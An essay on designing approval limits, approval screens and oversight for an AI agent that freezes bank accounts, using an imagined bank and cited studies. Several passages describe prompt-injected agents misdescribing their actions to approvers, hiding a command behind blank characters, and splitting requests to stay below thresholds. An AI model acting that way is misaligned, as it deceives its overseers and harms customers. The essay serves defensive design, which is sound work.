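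The EBA's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* already extend such tables to software. According to the text reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *Credit Decision Making*, a bank should set out the powers and limitations of each decision-maker "and of any automated models". Under *Delegation of Authority*, a rule from Saudi Arabia's central bank (SAMA), lending authority should match a person's level, experience, ability and character, and banks may tie it to the borrower's risk rating. SAMA also expects banks to review each level's authority periodically and have a system to detect misuse.

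An agent's record on a particular kind of case is roughly equivalent to a person's experience and ability. Larkfield could raise the agent's limits for a kind of case in which its past proposals were nearly always right. When the bank installs a new version of the underlying model, it should lower the limits again, because the record reflects the old version's performance.

Larkfield's table might start like this, with invented figures:

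| Who decides | What they may authorise |
|---|---|
| Agent | A two-hour hold on up to £5,000 in a personal account; a 24-hour freeze of a personal account that someone has used from a known mule phone |
| One analyst | A freeze of a personal account for up to seven days |
| Analyst and duty manager together | A freeze of a business account; restarting the agent after it reaches a limit |
| Head of fraud and head of customer service together | Freezing more than 50 accounts at once; any change to this table |

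The known mule phones are on a list of devices that the bank has linked to gangs. Larkfield normally requires an approver for freezes, but makes an exception for those based on these phones because past freezes on this evidence were almost always right. Changes to the table should need approval from the highest authority it lists, since anyone who can raise the agent's limits can approve everything the higher limits allow. *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that spend money, likewise requires a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions, in some cases with a biometric check.

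### Six limits and the failures they address

The agent's row needs more than an amount. Each limit below addresses a failure that the others would miss.

| Limit | Example for Larkfield's agent | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Value per action | Hold at most £5,000 | One large mistake |
| Number of targets | One account per request | One request that hits a whole list of customers |
| Total per period | 20 freezes an hour | Many small mistakes, or a large action split into small ones |
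| Protected targets | No payroll accounts or customers known to be vulnerable | A mistake that does far more harm than usual |
| Duration | A freeze ends after 24 hours | A restriction that stays because people forgot it |
| Expiry | The permission to freeze ends after 30 days | An old permission that nobody remembers giving |

Each freeze ends after its set duration, and the agent may place new ones only until its permission expires. The manufacturer's security team could use the same six limits. For example, it could let its agent isolate one workstation per request and up to ten an hour, but never the order server.

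A limit on totals has to be backed by a limit on how many targets each request can name. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), a monitor outside the agent updates its count after each action and halts the agent once the total reaches a threshold. If a single request could name 500 accounts, the monitor would halt the agent too late to prevent the harm. *Agent Contracts* also tells the agent how much of its budget remains so that it can ration itself. This may reduce waste, but an agent under an attacker's influence could ignore the information, while the monitor works without the agent's cooperation.

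Criminals can exploit a list of protected targets. If they learn that the agent never acts on the accounts of vulnerable customers, they will recruit those customers as mules. A protected account therefore needs an approver who can decide quickly, as does a server that a security team excludes from automatic isolation. The list will also be incomplete, because a bank knows only about the vulnerability that customers disclose or that it can infer from their records.

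*Human-in-the-Loop Agentic Banking* (2026), by Prometeo, a company that sells software connections to banks, recommends setting different limits for different payment systems. Instant payments are hard to recall, so an agent that sends money should have a lower limit for them. The reverse makes sense for an agent that stops money. Larkfield could let such an agent hold larger instant transfers than slow ones, because a slow transfer leaves time to ask an analyst.

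### A faulty rule that matches 3,000 accounts

One evening, an engineer at Larkfield updates the list of mule phones and mistakenly enters a popular phone model instead of the identifiers of individual phones. At 10 pm, the agent finds 3,000 matching accounts. Every freeze is within the agent's limits on targets and duration, and no account is on the protected list.

Without a limit on the total, the agent freezes all 3,000 accounts within minutes. At £800 of harm per wrong freeze, the figure from the earlier theft example, that is £2.4 million of harm. With a rolling limit of 20 an hour, the agent freezes 20 accounts at ten o'clock, another 20 at eleven, and so on, reaching 160 by the time the first analyst arrives just before six, which is £128,000 of harm. With a limit that stops the agent until a person resets it, the agent freezes 20 accounts and the harm is £16,000.

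The difference between 160 and 20 exists only because nobody responds all night. Both designs should alert someone the first time the agent reaches the limit. If that person withdraws the faulty rule within the hour, only 20 customers lose access under either design.

There are 2,980 requests waiting behind the limit, and a duty manager who restarts the agent without reviewing them will freeze another 20 customers. The gate should keep the old requests from running after a reset and show the manager what the frozen accounts have in common, which here is the phone model. She can then release the first 20 customers.

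Stopping the agent is much more expensive during a real attack. Suppose a gang moves £5,000 through each of 200 mule accounts overnight, using 25 new accounts an hour. The rolling limit lets the agent freeze 160 of the accounts and leaves £200,000 exposed. The agent that stops after 20 freezes leaves £900,000 exposed if nobody resets it. If the gang uses all 200 accounts at once and empties them within the hour, both designs freeze only 20, because the rolling limit allows more freezes only after the money has gone.

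With nobody on call, stopping the agent saves £112,000 when the rule is faulty and costs £700,000 in the slower attack. On these figures, stopping it is better only if such faults are more than about six times as common as such attacks. Stopping the agent becomes much more attractive with a manager on call. If she responds in half an hour and confirms that the attack is real, about a dozen accounts escape, and she can raise the limit for the rest of the night. Larkfield should probably pay for an on-call manager before it debates which type of limit to use.

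An attacker who knows about the limit might also trigger it on purpose, by getting 20 cheap accounts frozen and moving the real money after the agent stops. Enriquez demonstrated the opposite attack, in which the attacker makes security software disable too many accounts. One defence is to let a stopped agent keep placing two-hour holds while someone wakes up. These holds need their own limit. At £50 of harm each, 100 holds would do £5,000 of harm, but holding all the other 2,980 customers would do £149,000, more than the 160 freezes under the rolling limit.

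Larkfield can also count freezes separately for each rule, so that a fault in the phone list stops only the freezes based on that list. It would still need an overall limit in case several rules fail together. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, recommends a cap on each agent and an outer cap that the service provider enforces. The incidents concern the cost of running agents, not harm to customers, but the same approach can be applied to freezes. The account system itself could refuse more than 50 agent freezes an hour, even if the gate would allow more.

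### Standing permissions

The mistake with the phone list could spread because Larkfield had approved a kind of freeze in advance without specifying which accounts. A standing permission is advance approval for a class of future actions within stated bounds. It saves the approver from answering the same question repeatedly, but it also means she approves actions she hasn't seen.

The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built uses a much narrower kind of standing permission. When a user approves a request, she can also tick "allow similar". The gateway, not the agent, then writes the permission from that request. Recipients, accounts, file locations and web addresses stay fixed, while the amount and free text may vary up to a maximum amount and length. The permission covers one tool in one session and has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry.

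At Larkfield, an analyst who approves a hold on the £4,800 in the suspected mule account could also let the agent hold further transfers into that account until midnight, at most five times and up to £10,000 in total. If another victim's money arrives at 9 pm, the agent can hold it at once.

The target should stay fixed because the analyst's evidence is about one customer. A larger hold on that customer's account does more harm, but she has read the customer's file and set the limit herself. Moving the hold to another account would harm someone she knows nothing about. A short list of named targets is also acceptable if she has considered each one. AP2's *Payment Mandate*, part of the specification for Google's shopping agents, similarly lets a customer limit future purchases to a list of merchants.

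Kodathala and colleagues tested "allow similar" with simulated approvers. A hostile agent that had a legitimate reason to send status emails tried to send one to a new recipient. One simulated approver read the main fields of each request but sometimes missed a changed address. The other approved requests 30% of the time without reading them.

| Simulated approver | Unwanted email sent, without "allow similar" | With "allow similar" |
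|---|---|---|
| Reads the main fields | 20% | 0% |
| Careless | 30% | 70% |

The standing permission helped the approver who read requests, because it fixed the recipient and the new address didn't match. When the careless approver granted it without reading, that one approval also covered the later uses. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, and the 20% largely reflects the researchers' assumption about how often such an approver misses a changed address.

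A standing permission also makes the worst outcome more likely. Suppose an analyst approves requests without reading them 30% of the time, refuses any bad request she reads, and receives ten bad requests. If she decides each one separately, she approves three on average, and the chance that all ten get through is less than one in 100,000. If one standing permission covers all ten, the average is still three, but the chance that all ten get through is 30%. An attacker can also wait until she is busy to ask for the permission.

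Standing permissions may not save much work if each one covers a fixed target. In one set of simulated sessions, Kodathala and colleagues found that standing permissions made no difference, because no task called for a similar action twice. Fraud teams probably restrict the same account more than once, but most of their requests concern a new customer. A rule that lets the target vary, such as Larkfield's phone list, saves far more work but also needs far more protection. The bank should approve such a rule as a policy, test it on last month's logins first and limit the total it allows. No single analyst should be able to create one by ticking a box.

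Old permissions also accumulate. In *AESP*, an agent with several permissions may act if any one of them allows the action. This makes it easy to add a temporary permission during an emergency, but a new, stricter permission doesn't restrict anything while an older, looser one is still valid. Larkfield would have to withdraw the older one. Its ban on protected targets should override every permission. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

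The same AP2 document forbids a shopping agent from presenting another standing permission until it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. This rule is meant to stop an agent from using one permission for several purchases. But the agent itself has to follow the rule, and the document elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. Whoever checks the permission would need a separate record of its earlier uses to enforce the rule.

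### Why totals need a shared record

A gate can check the value of a single action from the request alone. To enforce a cumulative limit, which caps the total over a period, it also needs an accurate record of earlier actions in that period.

Under AP2's specification, the software adds the requested amount to what the agent has already spent, compares the sum with the customer's budget, and adds each approved amount to the running total. Kodathala and colleagues found that in Google's sample code this works only if the developer who installs it stores the earlier payments and adds them up. Otherwise, the code passes any payment that is under the budget by itself, so a customer who thinks she has set a $1,000 budget may have authorised any number of $900 payments. FARIGATE, a commercial gate that checks AP2 permissions, currently records budgets as evidence but doesn't enforce them across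 payments, according to its documentation.

A spending limit can also be wrong because its units are unclear. AP2's specification gives payment amounts in cents, but its sample budget is 1000.00 with the currency set to US dollars, and the budget's definition doesn't state which unit the number uses. A developer who guesses wrong sets a limit that is 100 times too high or too low.

Even with a complete record, an agent can exceed its limit if several copies of the gate read the record at once. Suppose the agent has frozen 19 accounts this hour and ten copies each receive a request at the same moment. All ten read 19 and allow a freeze, so the total reaches 29. *AESP* prevents this by checking the budget and reserving the amount in one step, much as Larkfield's executing service does with single-use approvals. The totals in *AESP* include amounts that are reserved but not yet spent. Dakota's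 payments product likewise counts scheduled payments that haven't run, according to its documentation page *Get a mandate's remaining budget*. The page also warns developers that if they check only the limit for each payee, they could exceed the agent's overall limit.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives three rules for a payment record that also suit freezes: write the entry before issuing the instruction, never remove or reduce an entry, and use the same identifier when retrying. If Larkfield's gate froze an account and crashed before recording it, the count would be too low and the agent could exceed its limit. If the gate records the freeze first, a crash can only make the count too high, leaving the agent one fewer freeze. Keeping every entry means that lifting a freeze doesn't restore the agent's allowance. Otherwise, an agent could freeze and release 500 customers one after another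 without the count ever reaching 20.

When an agent hands work to sub-agents, they have to share its limit. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, deducts each sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent minus five would have added five to the parent's allowance. It also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. The developers fixed both faults in the next version, and anyone who builds a counter for such limits should test for them.

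If the gate can't reach the record, it should send the agent's requests to a person, because it can no longer count the freezes the agent has placed.

### Choosing the threshold

The agent's normal workload is a sensible starting point for setting a limit. Suppose the limit is 20 account freezes an hour. If the agent averages ten an hour and the cases arrive independently, it will need to exceed the limit in about one clock hour out of 600, or roughly once a month. If growth raises the average to 15, it will need to do so in about one hour out of 12, or twice a day. Staff who reset the limit that often will stop looking for the reason. Real fraud cases also come in clusters, so false stops will be more frequent than these estimates.

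Some lenders dislike limits on counts. The EBA's draft guidelines would have had banks consider limiting the number of loans that someone approves under delegated authority. *Response to consultation Paper on draft Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* objected that the number follows the volume of business, so a limit would delay decisions for corporate clients. Another response to the EBA argued that the number of decisions doesn't track the risk a bank takes. The final text mentions limits on time and size instead. The objection to count limits is reasonable for loan officers, who judge each borrower separately. It is weaker for an agent, because a faulty rule repeats its mistake every time it runs, and an unusual count may be the first sign.

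Any threshold also encourages requests just below it. KPMG's *Your money, their agent*, which is mostly about agents that manage customers' finances, warns that automation can split activity into thousands of small steps and so strain thresholds designed for people. It calls a series of transfers just under the limits "micro-structuring". Limits over short time windows catch only rapid splitting. The gateway by Kodathala and colleagues requires a new approval after five actions or $200 in ten minutes, which caught the ten $50 payments. But an agent that sent four payments of $49 every ten minutes would stay under both limits and move about $28,000 in a day. Longer windows catch this, so *AESP* keeps daily, weekly and monthly totals.

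Requests can cluster just below a threshold even without an attacker. If Larkfield's agent works towards closing cases quickly, it may favour a £4,900 hold that runs at once over a £5,100 hold that waits for an analyst. The bank can check for this by comparing the number of holds just below and just above the threshold. If there are 60 holds between £4,500 and £5,000 but only eight between £5,000 and £5,500, the threshold is probably influencing what the agent asks for. An analyst could review a random sample of the smaller requests to see whether they are justified. The manufacturer's agent could do something similar by isolating an office's 50 workstations one at a time instead of requesting approval to isolate the whole network.

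### Why money limits fit freezes badly

A limit in pounds, like the value thresholds the FSB suggests, suits payments better than freezes, because limits based on an account's balance tend to give the least protection to people with little other money. If Larkfield let its agent freeze any account holding less than £1,000 without approval, the agent could block a tenant's last £600 on the day the rent is due. An analyst would review a freeze on a customer with £60,000, who probably has another account to pay from.

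Regulators often delegate their own decisions by type and consequence instead. The FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, sorts its enforcement powers by kind of action in *Delegations of Authority* (2024). With the agreement of the agency's lawyers, a regional director may issue a particular notice in the process of ending a bank's deposit insurance, but an assistant regional director may not. A UK regulator's *Levels of delegated authority* reserves for the board regulatory decisions that are high-risk, high-profile or likely to set a precedent.

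Larkfield could keep its £5,000 limit on holds and add a test based on what each hold would stop the customer from doing. The agent could hold the disputed £4,800 without approval, but a person would have to approve any action that blocks the money already in the account, incoming wages, or a regular payment due in the next 48 hours. In the motorbike case, the customer could then use his wages on Friday while the bank investigates the three transfers. Most of the facts needed for this test are in the account's history, but the history doesn't show when a cash withdrawal is for rent, so the gate will still sometimes let the agent leave an innocent tenant short of rent money.

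## Deciding what the approver sees

If a freeze would block someone's wages, Larkfield's rules send it to an analyst. She has a few minutes for each request, and unless she looks things up herself, she knows only what she reads on the approval screen. The text on that screen can therefore determine many of her decisions, and in a simple installation the agent writes it.

### Two versions of one request

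In the opening case, the agent might ask for the freeze like this:

> **Urgent: probable mule account.** This account received £4,800 from three unrelated senders in under an hour, after a login from an unrecognised phone. One sender is a fraud victim. The pattern closely matches known mule behaviour, and the money could leave at any moment. I recommend freezing the account immediately to protect the victims. I expect little impact on the customer.

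Most of this is true, but nobody has yet confirmed the fraud that the sender reported, and the last sentence is a guess. The bigger problem is that the agent left out details such as how long the freeze would last and the wages due the next day. An agent can write like this even if no attacker has influenced it.

Larkfield could instead have a trusted program build the screen from the stored request and the bank's own records:

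| Part of the request | What the analyst reads |
|---|---|
| Decision | Freeze outgoing payments from account 20417733 for 24 hours, until about 4 pm on Friday |
| Effect on the customer | He can't pay by card, transfer money or withdraw cash. Wages of £1,900 arrive on Friday morning, and he can't use them until the freeze ends. A £650 rent payment due on Friday will fail |
| Evidence for | Three transfers between 2.10 and 2.55 pm (link). One sender's fraud report, unconfirmed (link). First login from a new phone at 8.14 am (link) |
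| Evidence against | Account open for six years with no earlier fraud report (link). None of the £4,800 has moved (link) |
| Unknown | Why three people paid him. Nobody at the bank has contacted him |
| Alternatives | Hold only the £4,800, for two hours |
| If you refuse | He can move the money at once |
| How to undo it | Any fraud analyst can lift the freeze immediately. That won't resend the failed rent payment |
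| Agent's explanation | Closed by default. The agent wrote it, and it may be wrong |

The program copies the decision from the stored request, so the analyst reads the values her approval will cover. For most of the other rows, it runs the same lookups for every suspected mule. The agent doesn't choose the lookups, so it can't skip an inconvenient one. None of them will reveal the motorbike sale, but one line says that nobody has contacted the customer, which gives the analyst an obvious reason to phone him.

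The fraud team has to decide in advance which facts count as evidence against a freeze, so the row that shows this evidence may be nearly empty in an unusual case. The agent can add records to the row, labeled as chosen by the agent. If the program finds no rent payment, the screen should say "no regular payment found" rather than imply that the customer pays no rent, because he may pay in cash.

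Elastic recommends that a request answer five questions: what the reviewer is deciding, what data supports it, which target and parameters the action will use, what its effect will be and how far it will spread, and what happens if the reviewer declines or does nothing. This is untested vendor advice, but the last question is useful and easy to forget. The list omits evidence against the action and what is still unknown. A reviewer needs both when deciding whether to freeze an account, though they may not be needed for Elastic's own example, clearing a cache on one server.

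At the manufacturer, the person approving the request to isolate the order server would see how many orders arrive per hour, that the evidence is a connection to one known malware address, and that nobody has checked whether a technician caused the connection. They would also see the option of blocking only that address.

A trusted program can still display untrusted text. The three senders wrote their own payment references, and one could have typed "CONFIRMED MULE". The screen should put such text in quotation marks and name its author. The approval card in Kodathala and colleagues' gateway follows similar rules. It lists every recipient in the title, keeps names chosen by the agent separate from the card's own labels, and makes invisible characters visible. In one of their examples, the agent hid a command behind 3,000 blank characters, which would have pushed it off the screen. When they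 sent two payments, of 10 and 10,000, to different accounts through a software kit for the Model Context Protocol, the two approval requests were identical.

### When the agent's description is false

In another example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to her boss, and the agent, under an attacker's control, adds a blind copy to the attacker. The agent's description of the action mentions only the boss, while the trusted card names both recipients. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

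A larger test used 609 combinations of an ordinary task and an attack from AgentDojo, a public collection. In each one, the agent described the action the user wanted but requested the attacker's action. The approvers were simple programs. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Simulated approver | Agent's text only | Trusted card plus agent's text | Trusted card alone |
|---|---|---|---|
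| Compares the display with the task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Trusts the agent's words | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The 3% is a best case, because the program that compares the card with the task catches every difference, which no person could do. (The attacks in that 3% used actions that the gateway's policy allowed without asking anyone.) The program that trusts the agent ignores the card whenever it has the agent's text to read. A real analyst is presumably somewhere between the two, and the simulation can't show where. But it does give a reason to keep the agent's explanation closed until she has read the rest.

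Leaving details off the card also let more attacks through. When the agent described its actions honestly, an approver that sometimes missed differences approved 6% of attacks with the full card and 20% with a card showing only the payee and the amount.

The fullest results are for the 15 language models, from nine vendors. Each judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. They caught 30% of the attacks when they saw the agent's text and 98% when they saw the card. Every model did better with the card, and the weakest caught 90% with it. Opening or removing the agent's explanation made almost no difference to the models, but it did affect the program that trusts the agent.

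The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw only the agent's text. Of the 103 refusals, 88 were over placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real email contents. Without those, the rate would be about 2%. A bank could cause similar refusals by showing approvers a screen full of internal codes, since an approver may reasonably refuse a request they don't understand.

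Kodathala and colleagues tested no people, so these results are mainly useful to a bank that wants a model to review requests before an analyst does. The models' task was also easier than the analyst's in one respect, because each model received the user's original request and only had to check that the action matched it. Nobody asked Larkfield's agent to freeze this customer's account, so the analyst has no instruction to compare the freeze with. A trusted card would show her if the agent had named the wrong account, but not whether the customer is innocent.

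### How people do with different displays

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave each of 80 volunteers one of four displays and asked them to approve or refuse 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of them harmful. In a typical case, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, and only the file's history shows the problem.

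| Display | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Parameters, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts around their effect seems to have helped a little further and saved some time, but the evidence for that is weak. After adjustment, the effect-based display reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). When harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the two displays did equally badly, and people approved 7 of 30 harmful actions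 under each.

The volunteers were unpaid, came from social media and saw far more harmful requests than a fraud analyst would. Even so, the figures for harmless actions matter because most of Larkfield's proposals are correct. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 proposed freezes were wrong. If the analysts behaved like these volunteers, then with the best display instead of the short description they would stop about 15 more wrongful freezes and refuse about 55 more justified ones. The estimate of 55 is shaky because it rests on a difference of seven decisions out of 120.

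Freezes can also add up, like the steps in the auditor case. Suppose an analyst approves a 24-hour freeze on Thursday, a colleague extends it by a day on Friday, and the agent asks for one more day on Saturday. Each request looks modest on its own, so the screen should show that the customer will have gone three days in total without his money.

Adding facts doesn't always help, and a clearer display can make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first, one participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. This is another reason to take the facts on the screen from the bank's own records.

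For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than they were without the display. These effect sizes are rough because the study had only 12 participants. In the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers also noticed that people had trouble reviewing what was missing, such as information the agent had looked for and not found. The row for unknowns on Larkfield's screen is meant to help with that.

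### Automation bias

Accepting a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable is an example of automation bias, which psychologists studied in aviation and other settings long before language models. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about language models that check software for security flaws, summarises the usual division into two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An analyst makes an error of commission by approving a freeze the agent was wrong to propose, and an error of omission by agreeing that an alert about a real money mule is harmless.

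Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. Ben Green applied such findings to law and policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

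Newer studies suggest that the size of automation bias depends a lot on who is deciding and why. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome, while the other four all used experts on tasks from their own field. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an estimated 18.2% of the general public followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, compared with 8.3% of cadets at the US military academy.

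A trial at Microsoft found a large effect among professional analysts. For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 security analysts to sort emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Each analyst judged 25 emails and earned more for being fast and accurate. One group worked without AI, another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a third got the emails in the agent's order without knowing it. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each analyst's queue: a malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged harmless, and a harmless one that it had supposedly judged malicious.

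Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, while analysts without AI missed 17% of them. For harmless emails that the agent had wrongly called malicious, the error rates were 54% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

A freeze proposal is more like a verdict of "malicious", so the second comparison matters more for an approval gate. Bono concludes that the analysts weren't rubber-stamping such verdicts. That may be right, but each analyst saw only one planted error of this kind, and by a rough calculation the trial couldn't rule out an effect of 20 percentage points. Error rates were also high in both groups. Analysts earned four points for spotting a malicious email and one for correctly clearing a harmless one, which gave them a reason to call an email malicious when in doubt. A fraud manager who complains about every missed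 mule account but never about a wrongful freeze creates the same incentive, and improving the approval screen won't remove it.

The 46% applies to the alerts that the agent closes. If Larkfield has analysts check a sample of them, it should hide the agent's verdict until they have decided. In ordinary work, relying on the agent can still be worthwhile. Bono had told the analysts that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and seeing those verdicts raised the share of harmless emails that analysts judged correctly from 65% to 86%. That is about four more correct answers per queue, but also 0.29 more missed attacks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does. The paper is Microsoft's evaluation of its own product, which closes emails it judges not malicious without showing them to anyone.

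In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), staff at security operations centres said that as they hand more work to language models, they worry less about false alarms and more about the attacks they would miss by relying on a model. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking court rulings against parties who never responded. These rulings resemble a freeze in that the person affected isn't there to object. Reviewers with AI help followed some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes.

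None of these reviewers was deciding whether to freeze a bank account. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) covers fraud cases, but it evaluated an agent, not the people who read its work. The agent could give a coherent reason for disagreeing with a separate fraud classifier, but that coherence was a poor sign that the agent was right. People do much worse when an agent sets out to deceive them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that an attacker had turned their agent against them.

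### Changing how the approver decides

Asking for the approver's own judgement first has the best support among the remedies that change the presentation. *Trusting the Tool* summarises experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. Larkfield's screen could begin with the evidence and the unknowns and ask the analyst to choose no action, a hold or a freeze. It would then show her the agent's proposal, and she would make the final decision on that exact request.

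The approver will still know that the agent proposed to act, because otherwise she would have no request to review. Larkfield could weaken this clue by mixing in some alerts that the agent recommended closing. The extra step also takes time, so in a fast-moving theft the bank should place the temporary hold before asking her.

Requiring a written reason is harder to judge. It gives the frozen customer, or a manager, something to examine later, and it may slow down an analyst who would otherwise click without reading. But it can also discourage corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system and corrected its mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort. If Larkfield asks for a reason only when an analyst refuses, approving becomes easier than refusing, so both should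 need the same amount of typing. "Agree with agent" shouldn't count as a reason, so the form could ask which record most influenced the analyst's decision.

Showing the approver the case against the freeze is sensible because the agent's file is one-sided, though its form probably matters. The bank could ask a second model to write a counter-argument, but *From Text to Trust* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that more prose would help. In its experiments, people predicted incomes and reoffending with AI advice, and adding analysis written by a language model didn't significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the task alone. By that standard, "none of the £4,800 has moved", with a link to the account, is better than a paragraph on why the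 customer might be innocent. The second model would therefore be more useful for finding such facts than for writing the argument.

Letting the approver amend the action gives her a sensible option when she is unsure, although it doesn't make her better at spotting errors. Suppose, as in the earlier theft example, that a justified freeze saves £5,000 and a wrongful one does £800 of harm, while a short hold on the disputed money saves £4,500 if justified and does £50 of harm if not. If she can only approve or reject the freeze, she should approve it whenever she thinks the chance of fraud is above about 14%. If she can also choose the hold, it is the best option from about 1% to 60%, and she should freeze only above that. A large share of doubtful cases falls in that range, and in all of them an approver without the hold option has to choose something worse.

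The amendment has to be as easy as the other two choices, given what the labelling experiment found about effort. It should only make the action milder. An analyst who turns a 24-hour freeze into a seven-day one has proposed a new action, and someone else should approve it. An analyst might also pick the hold every time because it feels like a safe compromise. Elastic suggests tracking reviewers' edits to learn which parameters the software keeps getting wrong. If Larkfield's analysts regularly cut freezes down to holds and the holds prove enough, the agent should propose holds in the first place.

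## Preventing approval fatigue

A clear list of evidence and a hold button help only if the analyst looks at them, and by her hundredth request of the day she may be clicking without looking. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this by comparing two hypothetical filters for a coding agent, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. The second filter's extra reviews may not make it safer, because by the time a dangerous action arrives, the reviewer has approved hundreds of harmless ones and approves that one too. The paper treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. Its results come from modelling, but an experiment with more than a thousand people now gives the idea some support.

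### Why approvers stop checking

The simplest cause is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they meet it without consequence. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. The true shares are probably higher, because few people like to admit this. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all looked alike.

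Bad requests are also rare. If 5% of Larkfield's freeze proposals are wrong, an analyst who decides 130 a day sees six or seven wrong ones. If only one in a thousand is wrong, she usually goes more than a week without seeing any, and she learns from each approval that turns out well that checking was unnecessary. It is partly rational for her to check less. If a wrong freeze causes £800 of harm and she catches 80% of them, a careful review prevents £32 of harm on average at the 5% error rate, but only 64 pence at one in a thousand. When a review prevents only 64 pence of harm, the bank should stop asking her for approval rather than rely on her to pay attention.

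Time pressure makes both problems worse. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they had three hours to deliver some work and read nothing the agent produced. A fraud analyst has a queue to clear and knows that stolen money may leave the account while she reads.

Finally, refusing a freeze takes the approver more work than approving it and carries more personal risk. An approval takes one click and closes the request, while a refusal may require a phone call and often brings another proposal from the agent. If she refuses and the money leaves, she is held responsible for the loss, but if she approves a wrongful freeze, the customer complains to a different department. Larkfield could reduce this imbalance by counting wrongful freezes in the same monthly figures as missed mule accounts.

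These causes long predate AI agents. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, examined more than 25 million security warnings in web browsers. Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings about a site's encryption, compared with 33% for Firefox users. Part of the difference may be that Firefox remembered by default which sites a user had accepted, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings. In hospitals, a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, though many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient.

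Login prompts show how an attacker can exploit repeated approval requests. Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If the chance stayed at 1% each time, an attacker who sent 50 requests would succeed 39% of the time. Also in 2022, an intruder got into Uber's systems after a contractor who had received repeated login requests accepted one.

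### The planted command

Of the studies discussed here, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on approval fatigue with coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running most commands. In auto mode, a language model classifier checks each action instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

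A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study, in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous commands ran. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

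Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the total from 937 to 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same ones. (Six refusals are too few to put much weight on the exact figure.)

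Testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. This looks like fatigue, but people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have included more careless testers from the start.

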